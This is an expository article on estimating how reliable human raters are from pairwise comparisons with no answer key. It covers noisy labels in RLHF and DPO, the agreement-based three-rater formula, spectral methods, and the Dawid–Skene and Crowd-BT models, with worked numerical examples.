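# Estimating how reliable human raters are from their pairwise comparisons alone

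## What is being estimated, and why there is no answer key

Estimating rater reliability from pairwise comparisons means working out how far to trust each person in a group when the only evidence is their choices between two things and nobody has a list of the right choices. The problem arises wherever an organisation collects many human judgements. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives recommendation systems, votes over policy options and the fine-tuning of language models as examples. In language model training, the two things are usually replies to the same prompt.

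A rater is a person who says which of two outputs is better. A comparison is one pair of outputs that one or more raters judge, and each rater's answer is a label. A rater's accuracy is the chance that their label matches the true preference, and most of the difficulty is in defining "true preference".

### How comparisons train a model

Developers use labels in two main ways, both described in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each output a score, so that the outputs raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. They then train the language model to write outputs that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly, so that the chosen output becomes more likely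 relative to the rejected one than it is under a frozen copy of the model.

Both routes usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model. Every output has a hidden quality score, its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 2 and the probability that an honest rater picks A is about 0.88. Rewards of 13 and 11 give the same probability, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. At a gap of 2, about 12 in 100 honest answers favor the worse output, so a single label for B doesn't prove that a rater did anything wrong.

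A mislabelled comparison pushes the model in the wrong direction, often with more force than a correct one. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for both reward models and DPO, the strength of the push equals one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the label. If the model has already learned a correct gap of 3 for a pair, it gives the better output a probability of 0.95. A wrong label on that pair then pushes with a strength of 0.95, about twenty times the 0.05 of a correct label.

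Random errors also shrink the differences between rewards. Suppose careful raters would prefer A to B 95% of the time, but 20% of labels flip at random. The labels then favour A only 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), and the model learns a reward gap of 1.2 instead of the true 2.9. A still ranks above B as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

The usual test of a reward model can miss this damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between assistant replies, after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average learned gap halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for an 86-million-parameter model, and about 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Yet swapping 10% lowered the share of test pairs ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly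 destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The original labels also came from human raters and already contained an unknown number of mistakes, so the swap rates probably understate the real error rates.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how well wrong labels can be found one at a time. Suppose an investigator knows the true gap exactly, has one label, and starts from even odds that the rater reports the opposite of the true preference. The investigator's best verdict is still wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. A single label is therefore the weakest evidence of whether the rater reversed the preference when the pair is close, and close pairs are where Wu's swaps did the most harm. The paper's method weights each comparison,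 but its guarantee of finding flipped labels covers only comparisons with large gaps. Several hundred labels from the same rater provide far more evidence, which is why we estimate reliability rater by rater.

### Careless, random, reversed and colluding raters

Shejole and colleagues attribute unreliable labels to raters' limited knowledge of the subject, lack of time or effort, and rushing to maximise earnings.

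A careless rater judges some comparisons properly and guesses on the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe such a rater by one number, the fraction of comparisons that get full attention. A rater who attends to 80% of comparisons, and is always right when attending, has an accuracy of 90%, because half of the guesses on the other 20% are right by luck. A random rater guesses on everything and has an accuracy of 50%. Crowdsourcing researchers commonly call such a rater a *spammer*, as in the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024).

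A reversed rater tends to choose the worse output. Some raters do this on purpose, and others have misread the instructions, for instance by taking 1 as the worst mark on a scale where it is the best. A reversed rater with an accuracy of 10% is more useful than a random one, since flipping every label turns 10% into 90%. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, object to methods that simply filter out bad raters, because filtering discards information that flipping the reversed raters' labels would recover.

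Colluding raters coordinate their labels. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), simulated colluders all give the same randomly chosen label on a task to steer the majority vote. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* treats collusion as a particularly hard case because many methods of combining labels assume that, given the true preference, one rater's errors are unrelated to another's (conditional independence).

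One extra number in the Bradley–Terry formula can represent ideal, noisy, random and reversed raters, though not collusion. Shejole and colleagues multiply the gap by a trust coefficient, written β, which runs from −1 to 1 and differs from rater to rater. The formula then gives these chances of preferring the better output:

| Rater | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
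| Ideal (β = 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Noisy (β = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Random (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reversed (β = −1) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The noisy rater in the table improves as the pairs get easier, and would almost never be wrong at very large gaps. A careless rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons is right at most 90% of the time, however obvious the pair. A low trust coefficient better describes a rater who struggles with fine distinctions, while the coin-flip model better describes one whose attention lapses.

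### Gold comparisons

Companies usually check raters by mixing gold comparisons, whose right answers they already know, into the ordinary work. Shejole and colleagues call this the default approach on many platforms, but add that gold comparisons are often unavailable and that paying raters to answer them is inefficient and costly.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for a golden question. Its answer must be certain, because when opinion on a pair is evenly split, nobody can tell a thoughtful choice from a guess. It must also look like all the other comparisons, or raters may behave differently when they see it. A company needs between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since raters can game a smaller set.

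To find candidate gold comparisons, Liu, Cai and colleagues ran a reward model over pairs of outputs and took the pairs it predicted most confidently. On most of the six datasets they tried, human labels agreed with the model on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. In their trial with 90 raters from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, gold comparisons chosen this way separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than planted instructions such as "Please select the first option".

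The gold comparisons have to be easy for their answers to be certain. A rater who passes them has shown attention, and the trial suggests that attentive raters also label other comparisons better, but passing is weak evidence of how well a rater judges close comparisons.

An answer key is even harder to get when outputs are open-ended. Nobody can look up which of two poems is better, and an expert who judges them is another rater, and an expensive one. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a fully attentive rater from one who falls short of a set standard, such as attending to 80% of comparisons. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater, even assuming the expert knew the true preference probabilities. The fourth dataset required far fewer because most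 of its preferences were clear. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean inspecting several hundred of them. A company that could afford this could pay the experts to label the data instead, but it would still need a way to check the experts.

Their cheaper alternative is to give a rater the same comparison twice. A rater who guesses gives matching answers half the time, while an attentive rater should nearly always do so. The check needs no expert or right answer, but it measures attention, so a rater who reverses every label would pass. Catching that rater without an answer key requires comparing raters with one another. Under certain assumptions, the pattern of agreement between them is enough to infer each one's accuracy.

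### Three meanings of accuracy

A rater compares two replies to a question about the dose of a medicine. One is correct but curt, and the other is friendly but wrong. If the rater picks the friendly one, is the label accurate?

The reliability being estimated is not accuracy in the sense of matching an objectively right answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and computer code, which typically have such answers, with the mostly open-ended tasks for which developers collect human feedback.

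Accuracy can also mean matching what the population would prefer. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the population's preference as the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer one output to the other. If 80% of people prefer the friendly reply, a label favoring it is accurate in this sense, and the people who chose the reply with the correct dose count as mistaken. A randomly chosen rater would then have an 80% chance of being accurate on this comparison, even if everyone answered carefully and honestly. This kind of disagreement is not error, and Li and colleagues attribute part of it to differences in how people define a problem, interpret evidence and apply their values.

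What "reliable" means affects how to read published error rates. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that 20% to 40% of comparisons in real datasets are typically noisy. Where the tasks have no right answers, some of that "noise" may be honest difference of opinion.

Finally, accuracy can mean matching the rater's own considered view, the choice the same person would make on reflection or on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect no such view, because people answer questions they have no opinion on or form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their eye. Raters can also interpret the same word differently, with one reading "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. When the researchers left the most inconsistent raters out of existing rating data, the majority verdict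 on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters judged single items, so the figure does not carry over directly to comparisons, where a clear difference in quality may be easier to judge.

Wu tested pairwise comparisons by asking fifty participants to choose between pairs of replies and then explain their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91% of these 200 swaps. This does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because the page showed one reply without the other beside it, and some of the written reasons still fitted the reply that the participant had really chosen.

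The methods for estimating reliability assume that each comparison has one hidden true preference, and they estimate how often each rater's labels match it, without specifying which of these meanings applies. Huang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and say that it is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". They treat the hidden preference as a statistical summary of conflicting labels.

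The meaning of an estimate therefore depends on the data. If people judge solutions to mathematics problems and their mistakes are unrelated, a high estimated accuracy suggests that the rater gets the mathematics right. If they judge poems or personal advice, it suggests that the rater tends to agree with the group. Comparing different people's labels cannot show whether a label matches the rater's own considered view, because that requires asking the same person again.

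### What the methods need as input

The basic record contains the winning output, the losing output and the rater's identity, which is the format Shejole and colleagues use. An anonymous code is enough for the identity, but not every dataset keeps one. *RE-PO* (2025) presents a training method that estimates rater reliability and tests it on both kinds of dataset. MultiPref, a large set of human preferences, includes rater identifiers, so each rater could have a separate reliability estimate. The datasets derived from UltraFeedback, another preference collection, lack them, so the method treated all of their labels as the work of a single virtual rater.

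Something must also connect one rater's labels with another's. The most direct connection is overlap, the extent to which different raters judge the same comparisons. Huang and colleagues' method relies on several raters judging the same comparison. It can then treat a 3–2 split differently from a 5–0 vote, and give more weight to raters who have proved more reliable on other comparisons.

A shared reward model can replace repeated labels on the same pairs. Hosseini and colleagues let each rater judge a separate set of pairs and fit a single reward function to all the labels. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. No two of them have judged the same pair, but the labels can still be checked against one another because no reward function can give all three preferred items the higher reward in their pairs. The approach needs reliable raters to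 outnumber those whose preferences are reversed, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust coefficient would fit the labels equally well.

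## Why agreement between raters reveals their accuracy

Two raters who are nearly always right will nearly always agree, while a rater who guesses will agree with everyone about half the time. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) uses this pattern to estimate workers' error rates without knowing the right answers. The simplest version of the calculation needs three raters who have labelled the same comparisons. It assumes that their errors are conditionally independent and that each rater is equally accurate whether the better output appears first or second (symmetric errors).

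### The three-rater formula

We can code each label as +1 if the rater prefers the first output and −1 if the rater prefers the second, and code the true preference the same way. Each label then equals the true preference multiplied by +1 if the label is correct and by −1 if it is wrong. Over many comparisons, the multiplier for a rater with accuracy a averages a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, which is the rater's skill, b.

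Now multiply two raters' labels on the same comparison. The result is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. It contains the true preference twice, once from each label, and since +1 and −1 both square to 1, the true preference drops out. Only the two multipliers remain. Because the raters' errors are unrelated, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

m₁₂ = b₁ × b₂

Anyone who has the labels can calculate m₁₂, since it is the share of comparisons on which raters 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. A third rater adds two more equations, m₁₃ = b₁ × b₃ and m₂₃ = b₂ × b₃. Multiplying m₁₂ by m₁₃ and dividing by m₂₃ cancels the skills of raters 2 and 3:

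b₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) builds its estimator on this formula. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the same three equations for weak supervision, which is training models on labels from several noisy sources.

Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so that their skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. An analyst who doesn't know this, but has unlimited comparisons, would observe the following:

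| Raters | Share of comparisons on which they agree | Average product (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 56% | 0.12 |

For rater 1, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation gives square roots of 0.6 for rater 2 and 0.2 for rater 3, which correspond to accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6. Although rater 3 is the least accurate, the analyst could not work out the accuracy of the other two without rater 3.

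Raters 1 and 2 have an average product of 0.48, which fits skills of 0.8 and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.96 and 0.5. Even if the analyst assumes that both are better than random, rater 1's accuracy could be anything from 74% to 100%. A better analysis of the same labels would not narrow this range. Bonald and Combes show that, with two skilled raters, the probability of every possible pattern of labels depends only on the product of their skills, and that adding any number of raters who guess does not change this. Estimating each rater's skill therefore requires at least three raters whose skill is not zero.

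With three raters, the table still doesn't determine the overall sign of the skills. Skills of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2 would produce the same table, because the minus signs cancel in every product. Bonald and Combes show that no amount of data can distinguish the two cases when the better output is equally likely to appear first or second. The labels can show that one rater opposes the others. If rater 3 reversed every label, m₁₃ and m₂₃ would turn negative, and rater 1's skill would still come out as 0.8. But the labels cannot show which side is right, so the analyst has to assume something about the group. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) assumes that every rater is right more than half the time, while Bonald and Combes assume only that the average skill is positive.

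### Raters who favour the first output

Suppose three raters ignore the outputs, and each picks the first one 80% of the time. Any two of them agree on 68% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the average product for each pair is 0.36. The three-rater formula then gives each rater a skill of 0.6, or an accuracy of 80%, although all three are guessing.

Raw agreement rises when two raters both favor the first position, and using covariance instead corrects for this. The covariance of two raters' labels is their average product minus the product of their average labels. If two raters guess independently and each picks the first output 80% of the time, their labels (+1 for the first output, −1 for the second) each average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average product is 0.36, so the covariance is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0. Covariance is positive only if two raters choose the first output on the same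 comparisons more often than their individual habits would produce.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove a general version that drops the assumption of symmetric errors. They measure each rater by balanced accuracy, which here means the average of two figures: the rater's accuracy when the first output is better and the rater's accuracy when the second is better. If skill is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, then

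covariance of raters 1 and 2 = (1 − d²) × b₁ × b₂

where d is the share of comparisons in which the first output is truly better minus the share in which the second is.

The factor 1 − d² shrinks the estimates when the true labels are unbalanced. If a developer always shows a new model's reply first, and that reply is better 80% of the time, then d is 0.6 and every covariance is 0.64 times what it would be with balanced labels. The three-rater formula would then estimate each rater's skill at 80% of its true value, so a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 would appear to have an accuracy of 0.82. The ranking of the raters would stay correct. If the first reply were always better, d would be 1 and every covariance would be zero, so the raters' skills could not be estimated from the covariances.

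Developers can avoid this problem in pairwise comparisons by tossing a coin each time to decide which output appears first. The better output then appears first half the time, regardless of where it came from, so d is zero. This isn't always possible in other fields. A doctor, for example, can't choose at random which patients are ill. For such cases, *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows that adding statistics on three raters at a time makes it possible to estimate both the imbalance and each rater's accuracy on each kind of question.

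The coin toss must determine the order in which raters see the outputs. If the developer only swapped the order in the records afterwards, the true labels would be balanced, but each guesser's average label would become zero while any two guessers still agreed 68% of the time. Their covariance would then be 0.36, and they would look skilled again. The developer could instead toss a separate coin for each rater. A habit of choosing the first position then favours different outputs for different raters and behaves like random error. Raw agreement is then enough to estimate accuracy, as long as the labels record which output won rather than which position.

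### More than three raters

With 50 raters, an analyst could estimate each rater's skill from 1,176 pairs of the other raters. These estimates would all be the same if the data were unlimited, but with real data they differ. *Fast and Three-rious* takes their mean or median.

Parisi and colleagues use all the covariances at once. When the true labels are balanced, they start from a table with one row and one column per rater, in which each entry is the product of two skills. For the three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, it would be:

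| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Rater 2 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Rater 3 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Each row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, the raters' skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the matrix has rank one. Any statistics package can compute its leading eigenvector, (0.78, 0.59, 0.20), which is that list multiplied by a constant. Sorting the entries ranks the raters from most to least skilled, apart from the uncertainty about the overall sign. Methods that work this way are called spectral methods.

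Each diagonal entry should be a rater's squared skill, but the covariance of a rater's labels with themselves is their variance, which is 1 when the rater chooses each side equally often. Putting 1s on the diagonal of the small example would make rater 2 appear 98% as skilled as rater 1, when the true figure is 75%. Parisi and colleagues therefore estimate the diagonal from the other entries. They take logarithms, which turns each product of two skills into a sum, and then use ordinary least squares to find the values that best match the off-diagonal entries. They leave out covariances smaller than about two standard errors, because the logarithm of a number near zero is very unstable. The correction matters less in large groups of skilled raters, and in the paper's simulations the uncorrected version ranked raters only slightly less accurately.

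With four or more raters, the analyst can also test the model. Three raters give three products for three unknown skills, which leaves nothing to check. Four raters give six products for four skills, and if the model holds, m₁₂ × m₃₄, m₁₃ × m₂₄ and m₁₄ × m₂₃ should all be equal. For larger groups, the analyst can check how much of the corrected covariance matrix the leading eigenvector explains. Parisi and colleagues tried this on 17 datasets, with 33 machine-learning classifiers in place of human raters. Where the classifiers' errors were close to independent, the leading eigenvector accounted for more than 80% of the total. In datasets where many classifiers did little better than guessing, it accounted for about 51% on average, and the next one for 15%. Raters who all simply favoured longer replies could also pass this test, so passing it doesn't prove that the raters are accurate.

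In practice, many pairs of raters have no comparisons in common, so their entries in the matrix are missing. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) treats skill estimation as filling these gaps. If raters 1 and 4 share no comparisons, the product of their skills must still equal m₁₂ × m₃₄ / m₂₃. The skills themselves can be determined only if the overlaps include a closed loop with an odd number of raters, such as three raters who each share comparisons with the other two. If the only overlaps are between raters 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, multiplying the skills of raters 1 and 3 by 1.1 and dividing those of raters 2 and 4 by 1.1 leaves every observed product unchanged.

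### The Spectral Meta-Learner

Once an analyst has estimated the raters' skills, the next step is usually to combine their labels into one verdict per comparison. A majority vote counts everyone equally. The Spectral Meta-Learner, which Parisi and colleagues introduced, takes a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is their entry in the leading eigenvector:

verdict = sign of (v₁ × label 1 + v₂ × label 2 + …)

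The method gives a negative weight to a rater whose labels are reversed, which flips them, and a weight near zero to a rater who labels at random. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) later applied the method to pairwise preferences.

These weights are an approximation. If the skills were known exactly, the best weight for a rater would be the logarithm of a / (1 − a), the rater's odds of being right. For raters who are slightly better than random, this is almost proportional to skill, and Parisi and colleagues derive their method by treating it as proportional. The approximation gives the best raters too little influence. A perfect rater should have infinite weight and decide every comparison alone, but the Spectral Meta-Learner assigns a finite weight.

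For the three raters in the example, the ideal weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. Rater 1 outweighs the other two combined, so the best rule is to follow rater 1, who is right 90% of the time. The Spectral Meta-Learner's weights are proportional to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the vote is tied whenever raters 2 and 3 both disagree with rater 1. If a coin toss breaks the ties, the verdict is right 88.8% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote.

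Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, the Spectral Meta-Learner, can do worse than the single best rater. They prove that if all the other raters are equally good and better than random, the shortfall shrinks exponentially as the number of raters grows. In the same setting, if the raters' skills are known, the method is always at least as accurate as a majority vote.

They also simulated 100 independent raters who each answered 600 questions, with balanced accuracies spread between 0.3 and 0.8. The rater with the largest eigenvector entry was the most accurate in at least 80% of runs, and the method placed the most accurate rater in its top five in more than 99%. Even scoring the raters against an answer key would not always identify the best one, because an accuracy of 0.8 measured on 600 questions has a standard error of about 0.016, while raters next to each other in the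 accuracy ranking were on average only 0.005 apart.

### How many shared comparisons are enough

The average products are estimates when the number of comparisons is limited. If two raters with true product m share N comparisons, the standard error of their average product is √((1 − m²) / N), which is close to 1/√N when m is small. In the example, raters 2 and 3 have a true product of 0.12. The standard error of their average is about 0.1 with 100 shared comparisons, nearly as large as the true product, and about 0.01 with 10,000.

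This matters because the formula for rater 1 divides by m₂₃. Suppose the other two products are exactly right and m₂₃ is off by one standard error. The estimates of rater 1's skill, which is really 0.8, would then be:

| Shared comparisons | m₂₃ one standard error too high | m₂₃ one standard error too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 1.96 (impossible) |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

With 100 comparisons, m₂₃ would come out negative about one time in ten, and the formula would then usually give a negative number for rater 1's squared skill.

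The problem comes from rater 3's low skill. If rater 3 were as good as rater 2, m₂₃ would be 0.36, and with 100 comparisons the same calculation would give estimates between 0.71 and 0.93. For this reason, Bonald and Combes's method, Triangular Estimation, estimates each rater's skill using the two other raters whose labels are most strongly related to each other, rather than averaging over all possible pairs.

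Two raters may share far fewer comparisons than each of them labels. If a company collects 10,000 comparisons and gives each rater a random tenth of them, each rater labels 1,000, but any two raters share only about 100. To get precise estimates from the same number of labels, the company has to give the same comparisons to more raters and so cover fewer different ones.

An analyst can also use the standard errors to report how uncertain each estimate is. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* calculates confidence intervals for three workers' error rates from how often each pair disagrees. The three disagreement rates are related because they come from the same answers, and this complicates the calculation. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* estimates those relationships and obtains much narrower intervals.

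Bonald and Combes prove how many comparisons any method would need in the hardest cases. The number grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (α² × s⁴ × ε²)

Here ε is the largest error in any rater's estimated skill that the analyst will accept, and α is the fraction of comparisons that each rater labels. To find the strength of the group, s, we take the two most skilled of the other raters for each rater, multiply their skills (ignoring minus signs) and take the square root. The lowest of these values is s. In the three-rater example, s is 0.35, which is the value for rater 1 and comes from the skills of raters 2 and 3.

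Halving the acceptable error therefore requires four times as many comparisons, and so does halving the fraction that each rater labels. Halving s requires sixteen times as many. Determining the overall sign has a separate requirement, and becomes hard when the raters' skills sum to barely more than zero. Triangular Estimation meets both requirements to within a constant factor and a term that grows slowly with the number of raters. No other method can do much better in the hardest cases.

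Triangular Estimation does well when almost all raters guess, but other methods can do better in easier cases. In one of Bonald and Combes's simulations, one rater was perfect, two had a skill of 0.55 and the other 47 guessed, with each rater labelling a quarter of 10,000 tasks. The largest error in Triangular Estimation's skill estimates averaged 0.05, compared with 0.46 to 0.55 for three earlier spectral methods. In another simulation, with only 1,000 tasks, half of the 50 raters had a skill of 0.3 and the other half guessed. Triangular Estimation's error was 0.13, compared with 0.04 for an EM algorithm that started from spectral estimates.

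Results on real labels are less encouraging. Bonald and Combes tested Triangular Estimation on six crowdsourced datasets with known answers, using the estimated skills to weight the votes. Compared with a majority vote, this cut the error rate from 14% to 3% on web search results and from 24% to 18% on bird photographs. On RTE, where workers judge whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the error rate from 10% to 38%. Low overlap between raters doesn't fully explain the difference between the web and RTE results, because in both datasets two raters would have shared only about three tasks if the tasks had been assigned at random.

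A method that assumes every rater labels every item can fail badly when labels are missing. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* reports that one such spectral method had an error rate of 49% on the RTE dataset, no better than guessing. A version adapted to missing labels reduced this to 9%, slightly better than the majority vote. On the bird photographs, which every rater had labelled, both versions had an error rate of 28%, compared with 21% for the majority vote in the same test.

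## Statistical models of raters and how they are fitted

The methods described so far estimate skill from how often two raters agree. Another approach starts with a statistical model, a formula for the probability of every label given each rater's reliability and the hidden facts about each comparison. The analyst then searches for the reliabilities that make the observed labels most probable (maximum likelihood estimation). This method uses all the labels on a comparison together rather than two at a time, and it needs no adjustment for raters who skipped most comparisons. But if the formula is wrong, the estimates can look precise and still be wrong.

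### The Dawid–Skene model

The oldest of these models comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true entry. Their model describes each observer with a table that gives the probability of each possible answer for each possible truth.

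For pairwise comparisons, the table reduces to two numbers per rater, the accuracy when the first output is better and the accuracy when the second is better. If raters can also declare a tie, the table needs six numbers per rater. The model has one more unknown, the share of comparisons in which the first output is better, and it assumes conditional independence. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* also describes a simpler *one-coin* version, in which each rater has a single accuracy.

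If the analyst knew the accuracies, Bayes' rule would give the probability that each output is better. A rater with accuracy a multiplies the odds in favour of their chosen output by a / (1 − a). Suppose raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote A, B and B, and either output was equally likely to be better beforehand. Then

odds for A = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 9 × (2/3)² = 4

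A is therefore the better output with a probability of 0.8, although B won the vote by two to one.

The analyst doesn't know the accuracies, and could calculate them easily only with the true preferences in hand. The EM algorithm gets around this by alternating between two steps:

- **Expectation step:** Treat the current accuracies as correct, and calculate the probability that each output is better in every comparison, as above.
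- **Maximization step:** Treat those probabilities as correct, and give each rater a new accuracy. This is the sum of the probabilities that their labels are right, divided by the number of labels.

In the example, rater 1 gets credit for 0.8 of a correct label, and raters 2 and 3 get 0.2 each. The maximization step also averages the probabilities to update the estimated share of comparisons in which the first output is better.

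Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure". Suppose the same three raters label an unlimited number of comparisons, and the analyst fits the one-coin version, starting every rater at an accuracy of 0.7. The first round changes the estimates to 0.705, 0.681 and 0.681, and the second to 0.712, 0.670 and 0.670. Further rounds move them to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, but in small steps.

A round of EM never makes the observed labels less probable, but *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* warns that the algorithm may converge to a local optimum, so the starting point matters. If the analyst sets every rater's initial accuracy to 0.5, every comparison has even odds and the estimates never move. Starting every rater at 0.3 leads to accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the mirror image of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

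### When some comparisons are harder than others

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that a rater is equally accurate on all comparisons with the same true answer. Suppose instead that half the comparisons are so obvious that every rater gets them right, and the other half are so close that every rater is in effect guessing at random. Each rater's true accuracy is then 0.75.

Two raters always agree on the obvious comparisons and agree half the time on the close ones, so their average product is 0.5. The three-rater formula gives a squared skill of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5, so the estimated skill is 0.71 and the estimated accuracy is 0.85, well above the true figure. With three raters, the one-coin model gives the same overestimate, because accuracies of 0.85 reproduce the observed labels perfectly. The error comes from assuming conditional independence, which fails here because a rater errs only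 on close comparisons, where the others are also more likely to be wrong.

The inflated accuracies make the verdicts far too confident. When three raters with accuracies of 0.85 agree, the model calculates about a 0.5% chance that they are all wrong. The true figure in this example is 10%, because a fifth of the unanimous votes are chance agreements on close comparisons, and half of those are wrong.

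A fourth rater makes the problem visible, though not through the check on pairs of raters described earlier. All six average products are 0.5, so that check passes. The analyst has to count how the votes split:

| Split among four raters | Actual share of comparisons | Share the one-coin model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 56% | 53% |
| 3–1 | 25% | 38% |
| 2–2 | 19% | 9% |

Even splits are twice as common as they should be, which is a sign that some comparisons are much harder than others.

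One remedy is to give every comparison its own difficulty. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes several models that do this, including GLAD, which extends the one-coin model. This adds an unknown for every comparison, when each comparison may have only a handful of labels. Pairwise comparisons can be modeled with fewer unknowns, because the gap in reward between the two outputs already measures how easy they are to tell apart. A set of 100 outputs makes 4,950 possible pairs but has only 100 rewards to estimate.

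### Two models that use the gap

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added rater quality to the Bradley–Terry model. In their model, Crowd-BT, each rater has a number q between 0 and 1. Writing σ for the logistic function, the chance of preferring the better output is

q × σ(gap) + (1 − q) × σ(−gap)

With probability q, the rater gives the answer an ideal Bradley–Terry rater would give, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A rater with a q of 0.5 is guessing, and one with a q of 0 always reverses the ideal rater's answer. Reversing 20% of answers has the same effect as guessing on 40% of comparisons, since half of the guesses match the answer the rater would have given anyway. A q of 0.8 therefore describes a rater who pays attention to 60% of comparisons and guesses on the rest.

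In the other model, which has the trust coefficient β, a rater prefers the better output with probability σ(β × gap). It belongs to a family that *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) derives from Thurstone's 1927 model, in which a person perceives each item's score with some random error and picks the item that seems to score higher. The 2020 paper lets the size of the error differ between raters. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives the formula above, and a larger error means a smaller β. We call this the signed model because β can be negative.

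A rater with a q of 0.8 and a rater with a β of 0.5 look almost the same on close comparisons but very different on easy ones:

| Chance of preferring the better output | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rater | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Careless rater (Crowd-BT, q = 0.8) | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Imprecise rater (signed model, β = 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Even if the analyst knew the gaps exactly, separating the last two raters by two standard errors would take more than 7,000 labels at a gap of 0.5, but only about 70 at a gap of 4. A company that sends raters only close pairs, perhaps because these seem the most informative about the outputs, would learn very little about in what way a rater is unreliable.

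Using the wrong model can also give two equally careless raters quite different scores if they receive different comparisons. For a rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons, the signed model's best-fitting β is 0.79 if all the comparisons have a gap of 0.5, but 0.51 if they all have a gap of 4. The second value is lower because lapses on obvious pairs look like very poor judgement under the signed model.

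Inattentive raters don't always guess at random. Shejole and colleagues describe a relative of Crowd-BT called Factor-BT, in which a rater who isn't judging the items responds to irrelevant features, such as which item is on the left of the screen. The analyst has to know in advance which features might matter and record them.

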